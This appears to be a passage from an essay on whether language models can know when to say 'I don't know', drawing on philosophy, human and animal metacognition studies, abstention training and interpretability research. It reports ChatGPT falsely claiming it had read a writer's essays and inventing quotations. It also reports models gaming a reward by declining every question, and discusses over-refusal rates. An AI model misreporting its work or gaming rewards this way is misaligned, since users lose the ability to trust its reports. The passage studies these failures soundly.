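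Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, think neither the room nor the octopus gives a reason to doubt that chatbots have minds. They start from users' observation that ChatGPT understands questions and answers them. Anything that answers questions, they argue, probably knows things, and anything that knows things has beliefs. They conclude by similar steps that language models are full linguistic and cognitive agents. In their view, the thought experiments show only that such evidence *could* mislead. If you find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, you should suspect Jones of murder, even though Jones could be innocent. A sceptic has to identify something that understanding requires and the room lacks, and then show that language models lack it too.

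This is what Hattiangadi and Schoubye try to do with intentions. Cappelen and Dever would argue in the opposite direction, that ChatGPT obviously talks about Paris and so must have whatever that requires.

That only works if people are good at recognising minds from text. Cappelen and Dever say that they are, but people misjudged ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s. It used simple rules to turn users' statements into questions, and users felt they had a sympathetic listener.

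Observation is particularly unreliable when a chatbot describes itself. Stone and Stojnić discuss an exchange that the writer Amanda Guinzburg published in June 2025. She had asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent, and it said it would judge them by reading them, as an editor would. It called one essay "stunning" without having retrieved it. When she became suspicious, it assured her it was reading "every word" and quoted lines she hadn't written.

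Cappelen and Dever could accept all this. They warn against treating mistakes as evidence against a mind, since children make things up and nobody doubts that children have minds. But if ChatGPT is a full agent, the false things it told Guinzburg about what it had read show that being a full agent doesn't make a speaker reliable about itself. Even if Cappelen and Dever are completely right, we still don't know whether a model says "that's outside my area" when it is true.

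### Understanding as an ability

Daniel Dennett rejected the assumption, common to many of these arguments, that a system must have understanding before it can do clever things. In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017) he argued for "competence without comprehension". A calculator gets sums right without knowing what arithmetic is, and evolution produced skilled animals long before any of them could explain what they were doing. Dennett thought comprehension is built out of competences like these and comes in degrees. He also complained that the Chinese Room encourages people to picture a man shuffling a few slips of paper, when a program that could hold a conversation would be enormously complicated.

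If Dennett is right, a model could become competent at declining questions without first understanding what declining means. It would come to understand "that's outside my area" gradually, as it became able to do more with the phrase, such as explaining why a question was too hard or saying who might know the answer.

Researchers can test for understanding in this sense. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could apply concepts they could define. They named the failure to do so after Potemkin villages, elaborate facades with nothing behind them. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, then recognised that it didn't rhyme.

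"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly. They got about 28% of classification questions wrong, where guessing would get 50% wrong. (The published figure is 0.55, on a scale where guessing scores 1.) They also failed 40% of the time when producing an example and 40% of the time when editing one.

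In a separate test, models wrote an example or a non-example of a concept and later judged whether what they had written was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, but o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, did so less than 2% of the time. These models are all well behind current ones, so the size of the problem today may be very different.

Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that models can pass tests designed for people without understanding the material. They assume that people who can define a concept can also use it, so a good definition is evidence of understanding in people but not in models. That assumption is doubtful, because students often memorise definitions for an exam and then can't apply them. They partly address this by also requiring models to classify several examples correctly before counting them as having passed, but performance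 on further questions improved only modestly. They didn't give the tasks to people, so we don't know how much of the 28% is peculiar to models. Some of the questions were also debatable, such as whether posts from the Reddit forum "AmIOverreacting" showed particular psychological biases.

The gap between defining a concept and applying it matters for self-assessment, whatever the human scores would have been. A model can easily explain what it means for a question to be outside someone's area, because its training text is full of explanations. Applying the phrase to itself is harder. A model can learn from other people's examples whether a poem is a haiku, because the answer is the same for everyone. But it can't learn in this way whether a question is outside its own area, because the answer depends on the model itself and can't be contained in text written before it existed.

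### A fuel gauge asserts nothing

Hattiangadi and Schoubye have to explain why chatbots seem meaningful and are useful if their outputs mean nothing. They compare a chatbot's output to an ant's trail that happens to look like an English sentence. A reader can interpret the trail by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it. They call the result ersatz meaning, and accept that people can gain knowledge by interpreting chatbots this way. Guinzburg could still complain that ChatGPT's statements were false, as long as she added "if we read them as English".

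We can't learn about an ant from its trail, but we can learn a lot from some other things that have no meaning. A fuel gauge has no beliefs about petrol and asserts nothing, yet drivers learn from it how much petrol they have, because a float in the tank moves the needle. A chatbot's "I don't know" could work in the same way. If something in the network varied with whether the model could answer, and produced those words when it couldn't, users could rely on them even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye were right about meaning. Users couldn't rely on them if the model declined every question about charters out of habit. The argument therefore bears on whether models understand the sentence and mean it (level 4). It leaves open whether they produce the sentence when it is true (level 2) and whether an internal state that tracks their knowledge is the cause (level 3).

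In one respect, "I don't know" is more like a fuel gauge than most chatbot output is. The gauge's manufacturer chose the letters E and F to stand for empty and full. Stone and Stojnić note that older text-generating systems, such as railway departure boards, get their meaning from their designers in this way, whereas nobody designs a chatbot's individual sentences. But developers deliberately train models to say "I don't know" when they lack an answer. To that extent, they have chosen what the words stand for, so the claim that the words are meaningless is less convincing here than for a chatbot's remarks about bats.

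If the argument succeeds, users lose something, because the model's outputs would not be testimony, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out. A physicist who says "that's outside my area" takes some responsibility for the claim, and you could reasonably be annoyed to learn that they knew the answer. Nobody can hold a fuel gauge responsible, so a driver's trust has to rest on the gauge's record of matching what is in the tank. Researchers can build the same kind of record for a model by asking it questions to which they know the answers, noting which ones it declines, and testing whether it could have answered them.

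## How people and animals judge that they do not know

Psychologists have compared people's judgments of what they know with their test results since 1965, when Hart introduced a procedure for doing so. Participants try to recall an answer. If they fail, they estimate their chance of picking it out of a list, then take a multiple-choice test. The estimate measures their feeling of knowing, the sense that an answer is in memory even though it won't come to mind. According to the psychologist Asher Koriat (1993), these feelings usually predict the test results better than chance, but far from perfectly.

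Hart thought that people have an internal monitor that detects whether an answer is stored in memory, even when they can't retrieve it. A person's "I don't know" would then be a fairly direct report of what the monitor detects. Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001), in *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics to Feelings of Knowing*, describe a growing tendency among researchers to abandon this idea for the view that people use clues to infer what they know. Such inferences would usually be about right, but could be wrong when the clues are misleading.

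If this is correct, it weakens the comparison that supports the view that understanding is required. The physicist may say "that's outside my area" without having searched what they know and found nothing about charters.

### Familiar questions feel answerable

Most people asked to name the mayor of a town they have never heard of will say "no idea" at once. They will probably take longer if they once visited the town and half remember a name on a poster. In 1981 Sam Glucksberg and Michael McCloskey explained such differences with a two-stage model. People first check quickly for anything relevant in memory and say "don't know" if they find nothing. If they find something, they examine it and say "don't know" only after deciding that it isn't enough to answer the question.

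This model predicts that people will respond more slowly to an unanswerable question when it is made more familiar. Glucksberg and McCloskey's results supported the prediction, as did six experiments on people's memory for stories in *Knowing That You Don't Know* (Klin, Guzmán and Levine, 1997). Familiarity also made people more likely to claim knowledge they didn't have. It seems that a speaker can give a fast "don't know" just by finding no match, without a picture of what they know.

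Reder and Ritter, in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?* (1992), used arithmetic problems to test how familiarity affects the feeling of knowing. Participants saw a problem and had to say quickly whether they could retrieve the answer from memory or would have to work it out. The more often they had seen the parts of the problem, the more often they said they knew the answer, whether or not it was available to them. Practice on 25 + 39 made people more likely to claim that they knew 25 + 46, or even 25 × 39, which the experimenters had never shown them. A later study found that familiarity raised the feeling of knowing even when people had too little time to find the answer.

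Schwartz and Metcalfe, in *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments* (1992), separated the effects of the question and the answer more directly. People learned pairs of words and later tried to recall the second word when prompted with the first. Half of the prompts had already appeared in a task in which people rated how pleasant words were. This earlier exposure raised the feeling of knowing but did not improve recall. When people had to generate the second word themselves instead of reading it, their recall improved but their feeling of knowing didn't change. If the feeling of knowing came from detecting a stored answer, the results should have been the opposite.

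The physicists who dismissed a fringe paper partly because they had never heard of its author were using familiarity too, and it worked well for them. Researchers have since looked inside language models for a comparable signal that a name is familiar. GPT-4o's answer about the dead cat in the box resembles the mistake people made with 25 × 39, but the two mistakes may have different causes.

### What comes to mind

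In Koriat's account, people also judge whether they know an answer by how much comes to mind when they search for it, and how easily. In one of his experiments, people studied nonsense strings of letters, recalled as many letters as they could, and estimated their chance of recognising the full string among similar ones. Their estimates rose with the number of letters they produced, whether the letters were right or wrong.

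The estimates still helped predict later recognition, with a correlation of 0.55 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. An observer could have predicted recognition about as well by counting the letters each person recalled, which gave a correlation of 0.58. Koriat's explanation is that what comes to mind is more often right than wrong.

Some questions are exceptions to that rule. When Koriat asked Israelis which US state Yale University is in, nobody answered correctly and 42% gave a wrong answer, naming at least nine states between them. People who gave no answer put their chance of recognising the right one at 45%, but only 8% of them did. A different group, asked about the College of William and Mary, suggested no states and rightly felt that they didn't know. Both groups could have listed plenty of states, but only Yale's famous name prompted people to try to think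 of one.

Koriat and Levy-Sadot tested this explanation on 40 psychology students, who each answered half of 72 questions. The questions came in sets of four. One set asked who composed *Swan Lake*, who choreographed it, and who composed and who choreographed a much less famous ballet, *The Legend of Joseph*. People can name far more composers than choreographers, so more candidates should come to mind for the composer questions. The researchers chose questions that were about equally hard whether or not the subject was familiar.

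Students wrote an answer only 12% of the time. For every question, they also estimated their chance of choosing the right answer from four options. Their estimates averaged 49% for familiar subjects and 33% for unfamiliar ones. They averaged 45% for questions with many possible answers and 38% for those with few, although having more possible answers ought to make the right one harder to find. The questions with many possible answers were slightly easier, which may account for part of the gap. The number of possible answers mattered mainly when the subject was familiar, as the Yale example would suggest. When students did write an answer, they put their chance of choosing the right option at 77%, but only a quarter of their written answers were correct.

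People can also judge by topic. Koriat (1995) gives the example "I know very little about South Africa", which is close to "that's outside my area". Judging by topic doesn't require introspection. Hampton, in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (2009), compares two questions to a psychologist. If a colleague asks whether you remember the title of B. F. Skinner's first book, you have to try to recall it, and nobody else can do that for you. If a friend asks whether you could answer a six-year-old's question about psychology, you can rely on your qualifications and on what six-year-olds tend to ask. The friend could have judged this about as well as you. By this standard, the physicist's remark about charters may need no introspection, since a colleague could have made it for the physicist.

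### The dolphin and the monkeys

Animals cannot say that they don't know, so researchers give them a way to decline. In 1995 J. David Smith and colleagues published the first such study, with a bottlenose dolphin. The dolphin pressed one paddle if a tone was exactly 2,100 Hz and another if it was lower (1,200 to 2,099 Hz). A third paddle replaced the trial with an easy one. The dolphin rarely used the third paddle for low tones but used it more often as the tones approached 2,100 Hz, where it made the most mistakes. People in a similar experiment behaved in nearly the same way.

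Hampton points out that the dolphin could have learned to avoid certain sounds without knowing when it was unsure. The hard tones were always just below 2,100 Hz, so it may have learned that tones in this range seldom earned a reward. This would be like a model refusing every question about charters. Hampton suggests checking by moving the task to a new range, with 3,100 Hz as the target. An animal that responds to its own uncertainty should decline the hard tones immediately, whereas one that has learned to avoid particular sounds would have to learn which new ones to avoid.

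The dolphin also hesitated on hard trials, so it might have learned to press the third paddle whenever it noticed itself hesitating. Alternatively, it may have pressed the third paddle without judging anything, because the tone produced no strong urge to press either of the other two. Researchers call this response competition. Both explanations are much weaker if the animal has to choose before the test appears, because it then has nothing to hesitate over and no competing response to make.

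Hampton's 2001 experiment with rhesus monkeys included this control. A monkey saw a picture and, after a delay, chose whether to take a test of picking it out from others. It made this choice before the test appeared. A correct answer won a favourite food, while declining the test always brought a less attractive food. On some trials the monkey had to take the test.

The compulsory tests provide a baseline for judging whether a monkey declines tests because it has forgotten. Suppose that after a long delay a monkey remembers the picture half the time, scoring 90% when it remembers and 25% when it guesses. It will average about 58% on compulsory tests. On the tests it accepts, it will score 90% if it declines whenever it has forgotten, but only about 58% if it declines at random.

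Hampton's monkeys did better on the tests they accepted. They also declined more often after longer delays, and nearly always when the researchers had shown no picture, which had not happened in training. The pictures changed daily, so the monkeys could not have learned which ones to avoid. The study was small, and Shea and Heyes, in *Metamemory as evidence of animal consciousness*, say only that it suggests at least one macaque can judge its own memory. Researchers have since adapted the design to test when language models abstain.

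Other experiments tested whether this ability to judge what they know transfers between tasks. Kornell and colleagues had monkeys bet tokens on their answers before learning whether they were right. The monkeys bet more after correct answers, and still did so when the task changed from perception to memory. They also answered more slowly when they were wrong, so they could have based their bets on how quickly they answered. In *Rhesus monkeys generalize metacognitive responding across perceptual and memory tasks*, Brown found that monkeys still used the decline option appropriately when they had to choose before seeing the test. Brown calls the evidence for a general sense of uncertainty provisional.

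### A model without self-knowledge

Sceptics answer that a much simpler mechanism could produce these results. *Comparative Approaches to Metacognition* (Crystal, 2019) describes a model that Smith and colleagues published in 2008 to show what researchers had to rule out. In this model, the sure reward has a constant, fairly low appeal, while the appeal of taking the test depends on the strength of the memory, which fades exponentially over time. The animal chooses whichever option has the stronger appeal.

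The animal takes the test after a short delay, when its memory of the picture is stronger than the pull of the sure reward, and declines after a long one, when the memory is weaker. If there was no picture, it has no memory to draw it to the test, so it declines. Simulated animals that follow this rule avoid difficult tests and do better on the ones they accept, as Hampton's monkeys did. Other researchers have reproduced these findings with models built on standard principles of associative learning, in which rewards strengthen or weaken responses.

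Smith, Beran and colleagues (2009), in *Animal Metacognition*, reply that associative mechanisms explain some important results poorly. Differences between species may support their view. Capuchin monkeys readily learned to use a middle category for intermediate stimuli but rarely used an "uncertain" response, even when mistakes brought penalties. If declining were just another learned category, the capuchins should have learned to do it too. Crystal answers that failing a test doesn't prove an ability is absent, and capuchins did use the response more when researchers changed the rewards.

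Even in the sceptical model, an animal declines a test because of an internal state, the strength of its memory, which varies with what it remembers. That would be enough for level 3. Crystal doesn't count it as metacognition because nothing in the model assesses the memory. A language model that worked this way would decline to answer for the right reason, but sceptics could still deny that it had judged anything.

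Some evidence suggests that monkeys judge their memory through a process separate from remembering itself. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024) reviews experiments in which researchers temporarily shut down parts of monkeys' frontal cortex. The monkeys remembered as well as before but became worse at judging whether they had remembered correctly. This is hard to explain if both abilities depend only on the strength of the memory.

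Monkeys, like people, can be fooled about their own memory. In one experiment they were more confident when pictures had higher contrast, although contrast did not affect their accuracy. The effect may not be general, since Beran and Friedlein found in *Will Monkeys Wager Differently as a Function of Stimulus Fluency* (2025) that monkeys did not adjust their bets to how easily they could process a picture.

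### Carruthers's objection

The philosopher Peter Carruthers accepts that animals respond sensibly to uncertainty but denies that they need to think about their own minds to do so. On this first-order account, the animal's thoughts are about the world, and it does not need to think "I don't know". A dolphin that hears a difficult tone may see the situation as risky, or feel anxious, and press the third paddle because that is the safer choice. An ape that looks inside a tube before reaching for food may be curious.

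The controls that work against learned avoidance don't answer this objection, because an animal can feel anxious before a test appears and carry the feeling over to a new task. Even the brain experiments don't rule out Carruthers's view, because appraising risk could depend on different parts of the brain from the memory itself. The psychologist Josef Perner describes the underlying problem as distinguishing being in a state from knowing that one is in it, and behaviour alone may never show whether an animal has that knowledge. Hampton (2019) nevertheless thinks some metacognition in monkeys appears to depend on introspection.

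For self-assessment in language models, Carruthers's objection separates level 3 from level 4. If it is right, a creature can decline the right tests because of what is happening inside it, without any idea that it knows or doesn't know something. People may do something similar more often than they realise. The participants in the arithmetic experiment understood what "I know the answer" means, but when they said it depended heavily on how often they had seen the numbers.

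### Giving reasons and correcting mistakes

People can reason about what they know as well as react to clues. Koriat and Levy-Sadot distinguish judgements based on a feeling from judgements that people reason out from beliefs and memories. Collins's admission that he was no expert on artificial intelligence was a reasoned judgement.

Psychologists make a related distinction between procedural and declarative metacognition. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) show subtle signs of uncertainty* gives an example of a procedural rule: "if it cannot be remembered easily, then seek more information". An animal can follow this rule without being able to represent it. Declarative metacognition requires representing the rule, which is also necessary to explain or question it.

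Young children seem to act on how sure they are before they can say whether they know something. Perner (2011), in *Metacognition of Ignorance*, reports that children who guess what is in a box often can't say whether they knew or guessed until they are between four and six. But in another experiment, children aged three to five went to collect a reward before hearing whether they had earned it, and did so more often when their answer was right. Perner raises the possibility that young children just have trouble with words like "know", which might partly explain the gap.

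People can sometimes correct a false feeling of knowing using clues alone. Someone wondering where Yale is might think of New York, then Massachusetts, then New Jersey, and lose confidence because the answer keeps changing. Koriat later proposed that people's confidence depends on such consistency, and Steyvers and Peters note that researchers estimate language models' confidence in a similar way, by asking the same question repeatedly. But consistency is misleading when the same wrong answer comes to mind every time.

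In that case, the person needs a belief about the clue, such as "I only know the name because it's famous." This requires more than cues, because the person has to distinguish feeling sure from knowing and have some idea of how one can occur without the other. It doesn't obviously require consciousness or introspection, since people can learn about their weaknesses from exam results or friends.

Other people may be especially important to how humans judge that they do not know. O'Madagain and colleagues let children and chimpanzees choose between two boxes, then showed them a view that made the other box look better. Five-year-olds and chimpanzees checked again before their final choice, but three-year-olds didn't. When a partner pointed to the other box instead, children of both ages checked again, but the chimpanzees ignored the disagreement. Collins could reasonably cite this as evidence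 that human self-correction depends on social life, though the study tested beliefs about boxes rather than about expertise.

A language model can learn from text that famous names create a false sense of knowledge, and it can write "I only know the name because it's famous", but it could be copying that sentence too. The explanation would be better evidence of understanding if it affected what the model did next. For example, a person who learns that the number 25 felt familiar only because it had appeared on an earlier screen can discount that feeling for problems containing 25 and still trust it for other problems.

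## Training models to say "I don't know"

A model's pretraining text can't show which questions that model gets wrong, but developers can find out by giving the model a test, and then use the results for further training. The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Ask the model thousands of questions with known answers.
2. Sort the questions into those it gets right and those it gets wrong.
3. Train it to answer the questions it got right and to say "I don't know" to the ones it got wrong.
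4. Test it on questions it hasn't seen, preferably about new subjects.

The training examples depend on what the model itself can do, so this differs from teaching a model to imitate a modest physicist. If one model knows when a treaty was signed and another doesn't, developers train the first to give the date and the second to decline.

A model can get a question right by luck, so Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Know More, Know Clearer*, ask each question several times. They class it as "mastered", "confused" or "missing", depending on how often the model answers correctly and how uncertain it is when it answers.

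Researchers have used versions of this procedure since at least 2022, when Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to estimate whether they could answer a question. The skill carried over only partly to new kinds of task. The SelfAware dataset, published in 2023, tests whether models can recognize questions that nobody can answer, such as whether there is life elsewhere in the universe, when these are mixed with ordinary ones. A model could learn to spot the unanswerable questions from their wording, without any information about itself. R-Tuning, a method published in 2024, instead trained a model to express uncertainty about the questions it had got wrong.

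### Rewarding accurate self-reports

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) gave a model each trivia question twice, in separate conversations. One prompt asked for the answer. The other asked only whether the model knew the answer, and told it to say "No" if it was uncertain. The model earned one point for a right answer and another if its "Yes" or "No" matched whether its answer was right.

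Both points were necessary. When the researchers rewarded only the match, the model learned to reply "I don't know" to every question. That strategy can earn full marks, because a model that never gives a right answer is correct to say that it doesn't know.

Standard training methods adjust a model based on one output at a time, which makes it hard to reward a match between two conversations. The researchers instead made 32 copies of the model with small random changes to the weights, scored each copy on 256 questions, and shifted the model towards the copies that scored well. They repeated this 750 times.

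To measure the results, they needed something better than the share of matches. A model that gets 90% of questions right can match 90% of the time by always saying "Yes". Their main measure compares how often the model says "Yes" to questions it gets right (*h*) with how often it says "Yes" to questions it gets wrong (*f*):

d′ = Φ⁻¹(*h*) − Φ⁻¹(*f*)

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. The score is 0 if the model says "Yes" equally often for questions it gets right and questions it gets wrong. It is about 1 if the model says "Yes" to 69% of the questions it gets right and 31% of those it gets wrong. A score of 2.5 is close to perfect.

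They trained five small open models, each with 1.5 to 7 billion weights. The models scored between 0.04 and 0.64 before training and between 0.89 and 1.02 afterwards. Before training, the best of them, Qwen2.5 3B, said "Yes" to about 23% of the questions it got right and 15% of those it got wrong. After training, it said "Yes" to about 71% and 31%. The much larger GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since replaced, scored 0.94 and 0.95 without this training.

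Qwen2.5 3B also got better at the trivia, from 36% to 51% correct, which makes its improvement harder to interpret. But the smallest model's d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.93 even though it got slightly worse at trivia, so better answers can't be the whole explanation.

Simpler training helped less. When Park and colleagues sorted the smallest model's answers into right and wrong and trained it directly on the matching "Yes" or "No", its score rose only to 0.40. Training Qwen2.5 3B to give well-calibrated confidence taught it roughly how often it was right, but did not make it much better at telling which answers were right. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy shrank from 73 percentage points to 2, while its d′ rose only from 0.29 to 0.41.

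The new skill carried over to abstention. The researchers had never trained the models to say "I don't know", but they tried a prompt that allowed this reply. Qwen2.5 3B now chose correctly between answering and declining 78% of the time, up from 60%.

### Why ordinary scoring rewards guessing

Collins and his colleagues attribute models' response imperative, the habit of answering regardless, to the lack of a proper upbringing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to the way developers score tests.

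Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a pretrained model can't work out the ones it hasn't learned. Kalai and colleagues argue that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, under some simplifying assumptions. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in these cases, but most tests discourage it. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model never loses points by guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for declining and one gave partial credit. Developers who use such scores to choose between versions of a model will tend to choose the ones that guess.

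Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how sure it needs to be, and setting the penalty to match. If the required confidence is *t*, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model with probability *p* of being right can then expect this score from answering:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Multiplying by 1 − *t* leaves *p* − *t*, so answering beats declining only if *p* is greater than *t*.

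Suppose *t* is 0.75, which makes the penalty 0.75/0.25 = 3. A model with a 60% chance of being right can expect 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points if it answers, so it should decline. With no penalty, it can expect +0.6 points, so it should answer. Its chance of being right is the same in both cases, and it may estimate that chance equally well. Always answering therefore doesn't show that a model can't estimate its chances, because even a model that estimated them perfectly would always answer if only right answers counted.

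In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) compared two OpenAI models on 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and declined the rest. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined 63.2%. Ordinary scoring puts o4-mini ahead, although it made more than three times as many mistakes. But when told in the prompt that only right answers would count, GPT-5-mini declined 1.5% of the questions and got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini.

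GPT-5-mini also seems to have chosen well which questions to decline. It was right on about 43% of the questions it chose to answer. Answering nearly all the others added less than six percentage points to its score, which suggests it could have got only about 9% of them right.

The scoring argument depends on a model having some estimate of its chance of being right. It covers what the model should do with that estimate, but not where the estimate comes from or whether it is accurate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain. Abstaining prevents hallucinations only if models are uncertain about the questions they would otherwise get wrong.

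Kalai and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 how their answers would be scored. The models declined more often when the stated penalty for mistakes was higher. But when the penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question. Incentives may therefore not be the whole problem. Training may have left the models with a habit of guessing that one instruction couldn't undo, or they may have overestimated their chances of being right, and the scores fit both explanations.

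The researchers improved the models' decisions by asking each question twice and having the model decline if its two answers disagreed. With a penalty of 1 point, this raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30. The model's own answers contained useful information about when to decline, which it had not fully used when it answered only once.

### Training with penalties

Developers can also build these incentives into training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes rewarding models for saying "I don't know" and adjusting the size of the reward to trade accuracy against wrong answers. Moderate rewards reduced wrong answers with little loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

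In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) used a scaled-down version of the scoring rule above, in which a right answer earns 1 − *t*, a wrong one loses *t*, and declining earns nothing. In an early experiment, they trained some versions of Qwen3-14B with ordinary right-or-wrong rewards and others with penalties for wrong answers. When they scored both kinds with penalties on new trivia questions, the ordinary versions averaged −0.13 and the penalty-trained versions averaged +0.03. This supports the claim that scoring affects how much a model guesses, though +0.03 is only just better than the 0 a model would get by never answering.

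Their main experiment produced similarly modest results. Before training, the model answered 79% of trivia questions, and 43% of those answers were wrong. They then trained it with penalties in four slightly different ways. The resulting models answered 28% to 46% of questions, and 22% to 31% of those answers were wrong. Only one of the four methods scored above zero on average, and the results varied widely between training runs.

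The researchers got better results by training another version of the model as a separate checker, which judged whether a proposed answer to a question was correct. This checker approved answers to 31% of the questions, and only 14.5% of those answers were wrong. Such a checker could make a chatbot more reliable, but the model giving the answers would still not be assessing itself.

Neither approach worked well on NQ-Open, a second set of factual questions. Every version scored below zero, so a program that always printed "I don't know" would have scored higher. The scores were low partly because the automatic marking had rejected some correct answers. After the researchers corrected a sample of the marks, the checker's score was too close to zero to tell whether it was better than always declining.

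### What the model has learned

A model that declines more sensibly after training might have learned a list of topics to avoid, such as medieval charters. It might have learned to decline kinds of questions it often answers wrongly, such as those about obscure people or exact dates. Or it might have learned to decline when something in its own processing indicates that it lacks an answer, as level 3 requires.

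A model that declines successfully doesn't thereby show which of these has happened. Park and colleagues applied R-Tuning to a small model, and its score on R-Tuning's own measure of abstention rose from 15% to 93%. But when they asked it separately whether it knew each answer, its d′ fell from 0.44 to −0.24, which means it had become slightly more likely to say "Yes" when it was wrong than when it was right. Its replies matched its performance 78% of the time, but always saying "No" would have matched 79% of the time, because it got that many questions wrong. R-Tuning doesn't train models on that yes-or-no question, so the comparison is somewhat unfair. Still, a model that had learned to recognise what it didn't know should have been able to do better than chance.

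A list of topics should be little help on new subjects, which fits the poor results on NQ-Open. The models that Terven and colleagues trained with penalties also barely responded to the stakes. When the prompt raised the required confidence from 65% to 85%, models from two of the training methods answered only about two fewer questions in every hundred. The checker, which applied the threshold to an explicit estimate, let through about 41% at the lower threshold and 21% at the higher one. The models trained with penalties seem mainly to have become more cautious in general.

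The self-report training transferred better. Without further training, Qwen2.5 3B's d′ rose from 0.27 to 1.17 on the FreebaseQA dataset, from 0.34 to 0.84 on NQ-Open, and from 0.19 to 0.60 on WebQuestions. On school science questions, it rose only from 0.25 to 0.39. The smallest model improved in Chinese, Korean and Spanish after training only in English, but it got fewer than 10% of questions right in each language, so this is weak evidence.

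These results suggest that the models didn't learn a list of topics specific to the training questions. The models could still have learned to link "I don't know" to a style of question, because people who are obscure in one dataset are also obscure in the others.

Over-refusal, when a model declines questions it could have answered, isn't necessarily evidence of a crude list. When Park and colleagues asked three models the questions they had said they didn't know, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 82% right, Gemini 3 Flash 77% and GPT 5.2 54%. But the prompt had told the models to say "No" if they were uncertain, and all three got most questions right overall. Although Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually underestimated what it could answer, its "No" was informative, because it was wrong on 18% of the questions it said it didn't know and only 4% of those it said it did.

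Training doesn't remove this problem. When the trained Qwen2.5 3B could say "I don't know", it answered 41% of questions correctly, compared with 51% when it had to answer.

A model with a list of topics to refuse would decline easy questions about charters along with the hard ones. A model with perfect knowledge of its chances would also withhold some right answers. If it declines whenever it is less than 75% sure, it will decline many questions that it has a 60% or 70% chance of getting right. We therefore can't tell which explanation is right from the number of unnecessary refusals. It would be more useful to know whether those refusals cluster in particular topics or among questions where the model's chances are just below the threshold.

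Another way to avoid teaching a list is to leave refusals out of the training. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used about 70,000 examples to train models to compare two attempts at a maths problem and judge which reasoning was more trustworthy. They then gave the models ordinary maths training and tested them on AbstentionBench, a set of questions that includes some with missing information or false premises. The score combines the share of a model's refusals that are justified with the share of unanswerable questions it refuses. A model with 14 billion weights scored 5.6 points higher than one given only the maths training.

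The comparisons contained no refusals, so they can't have taught the model which topics to refuse. But nobody could answer a question that lacks essential information, so the model may have become better at examining questions and arguments without becoming better at judging what it knows.

The best evidence for a link to the model's own state comes from facts that Park and colleagues could be sure it had not already seen. They taught the smallest model half of the questions and answers in a dataset about fictional events, then gave it the self-report training using only real trivia. It got 51% of the fictional questions right, and its d′ on them was 0.65, compared with 0.20 before the self-report training. A list of real topics would not have helped with these questions, and their style probably would not have helped much either, since it gave little indication of which ones the model had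 studied.

Park and colleagues' conclusion that the model wasn't just relying on whether a question seemed familiar may be too strong. If the questions it got right were mostly the ones it had studied, it could have said "Yes" whenever it recognised a question, much as people who had practised 25 + 39 claimed to know 25 + 46. But even then, its reply would have depended on what it had learned, and nobody could have predicted that reply from the question alone.

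## Internal signals for familiar and unfamiliar names

The small model that learned about fictional events may have said "Yes" whenever it recognised a question. Its replies can't show whether it did, but researchers can look inside a network for the mechanism behind recognition. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) did this in *Do I Know This Entity?* with two sizes of Gemma 2, an open model from Google. They found that some patterns of activation appeared when the model read a name it had facts about, and others when it read a name it had no facts about.

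### How they found the features

Gemma 2 represents each token in a text as a list of a few thousand numbers. The individual numbers are often hard to interpret, so researchers train a second, much simpler network, called a sparse autoencoder, to translate the lists into more interpretable patterns called features. An autoencoder learns to reproduce its input. A sparse autoencoder does this by adding together features from a large dictionary, and its training penalises it for using more than a few at a time.

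The autoencoder learns features without labels, so people work out what each feature means by reading the texts that activate it. One feature in a Gemma model responds to phrases like "remains under investigation". The method can miss features, since nothing guarantees that the dictionary is complete (*Steering LLMs?*, 2026).

Ferrando and colleagues collected the names of basketball players, films, songs and cities, and had the model complete sentences stating facts about them, such as a player's birthplace. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they dropped the rest. These labels are rough, because a model can guess a birthplace correctly, or know a film well but not the facts in the test.

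They then gave each feature a separation score:

score = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

Suppose a feature activates on 180 of 200 known players and 10 of 200 unknown ones. Its score is 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. A feature that activates on every name scores 1 − 1 = 0, however strongly it responds. The researchers subtracted the known fraction from the unknown fraction to find features for unknown names.

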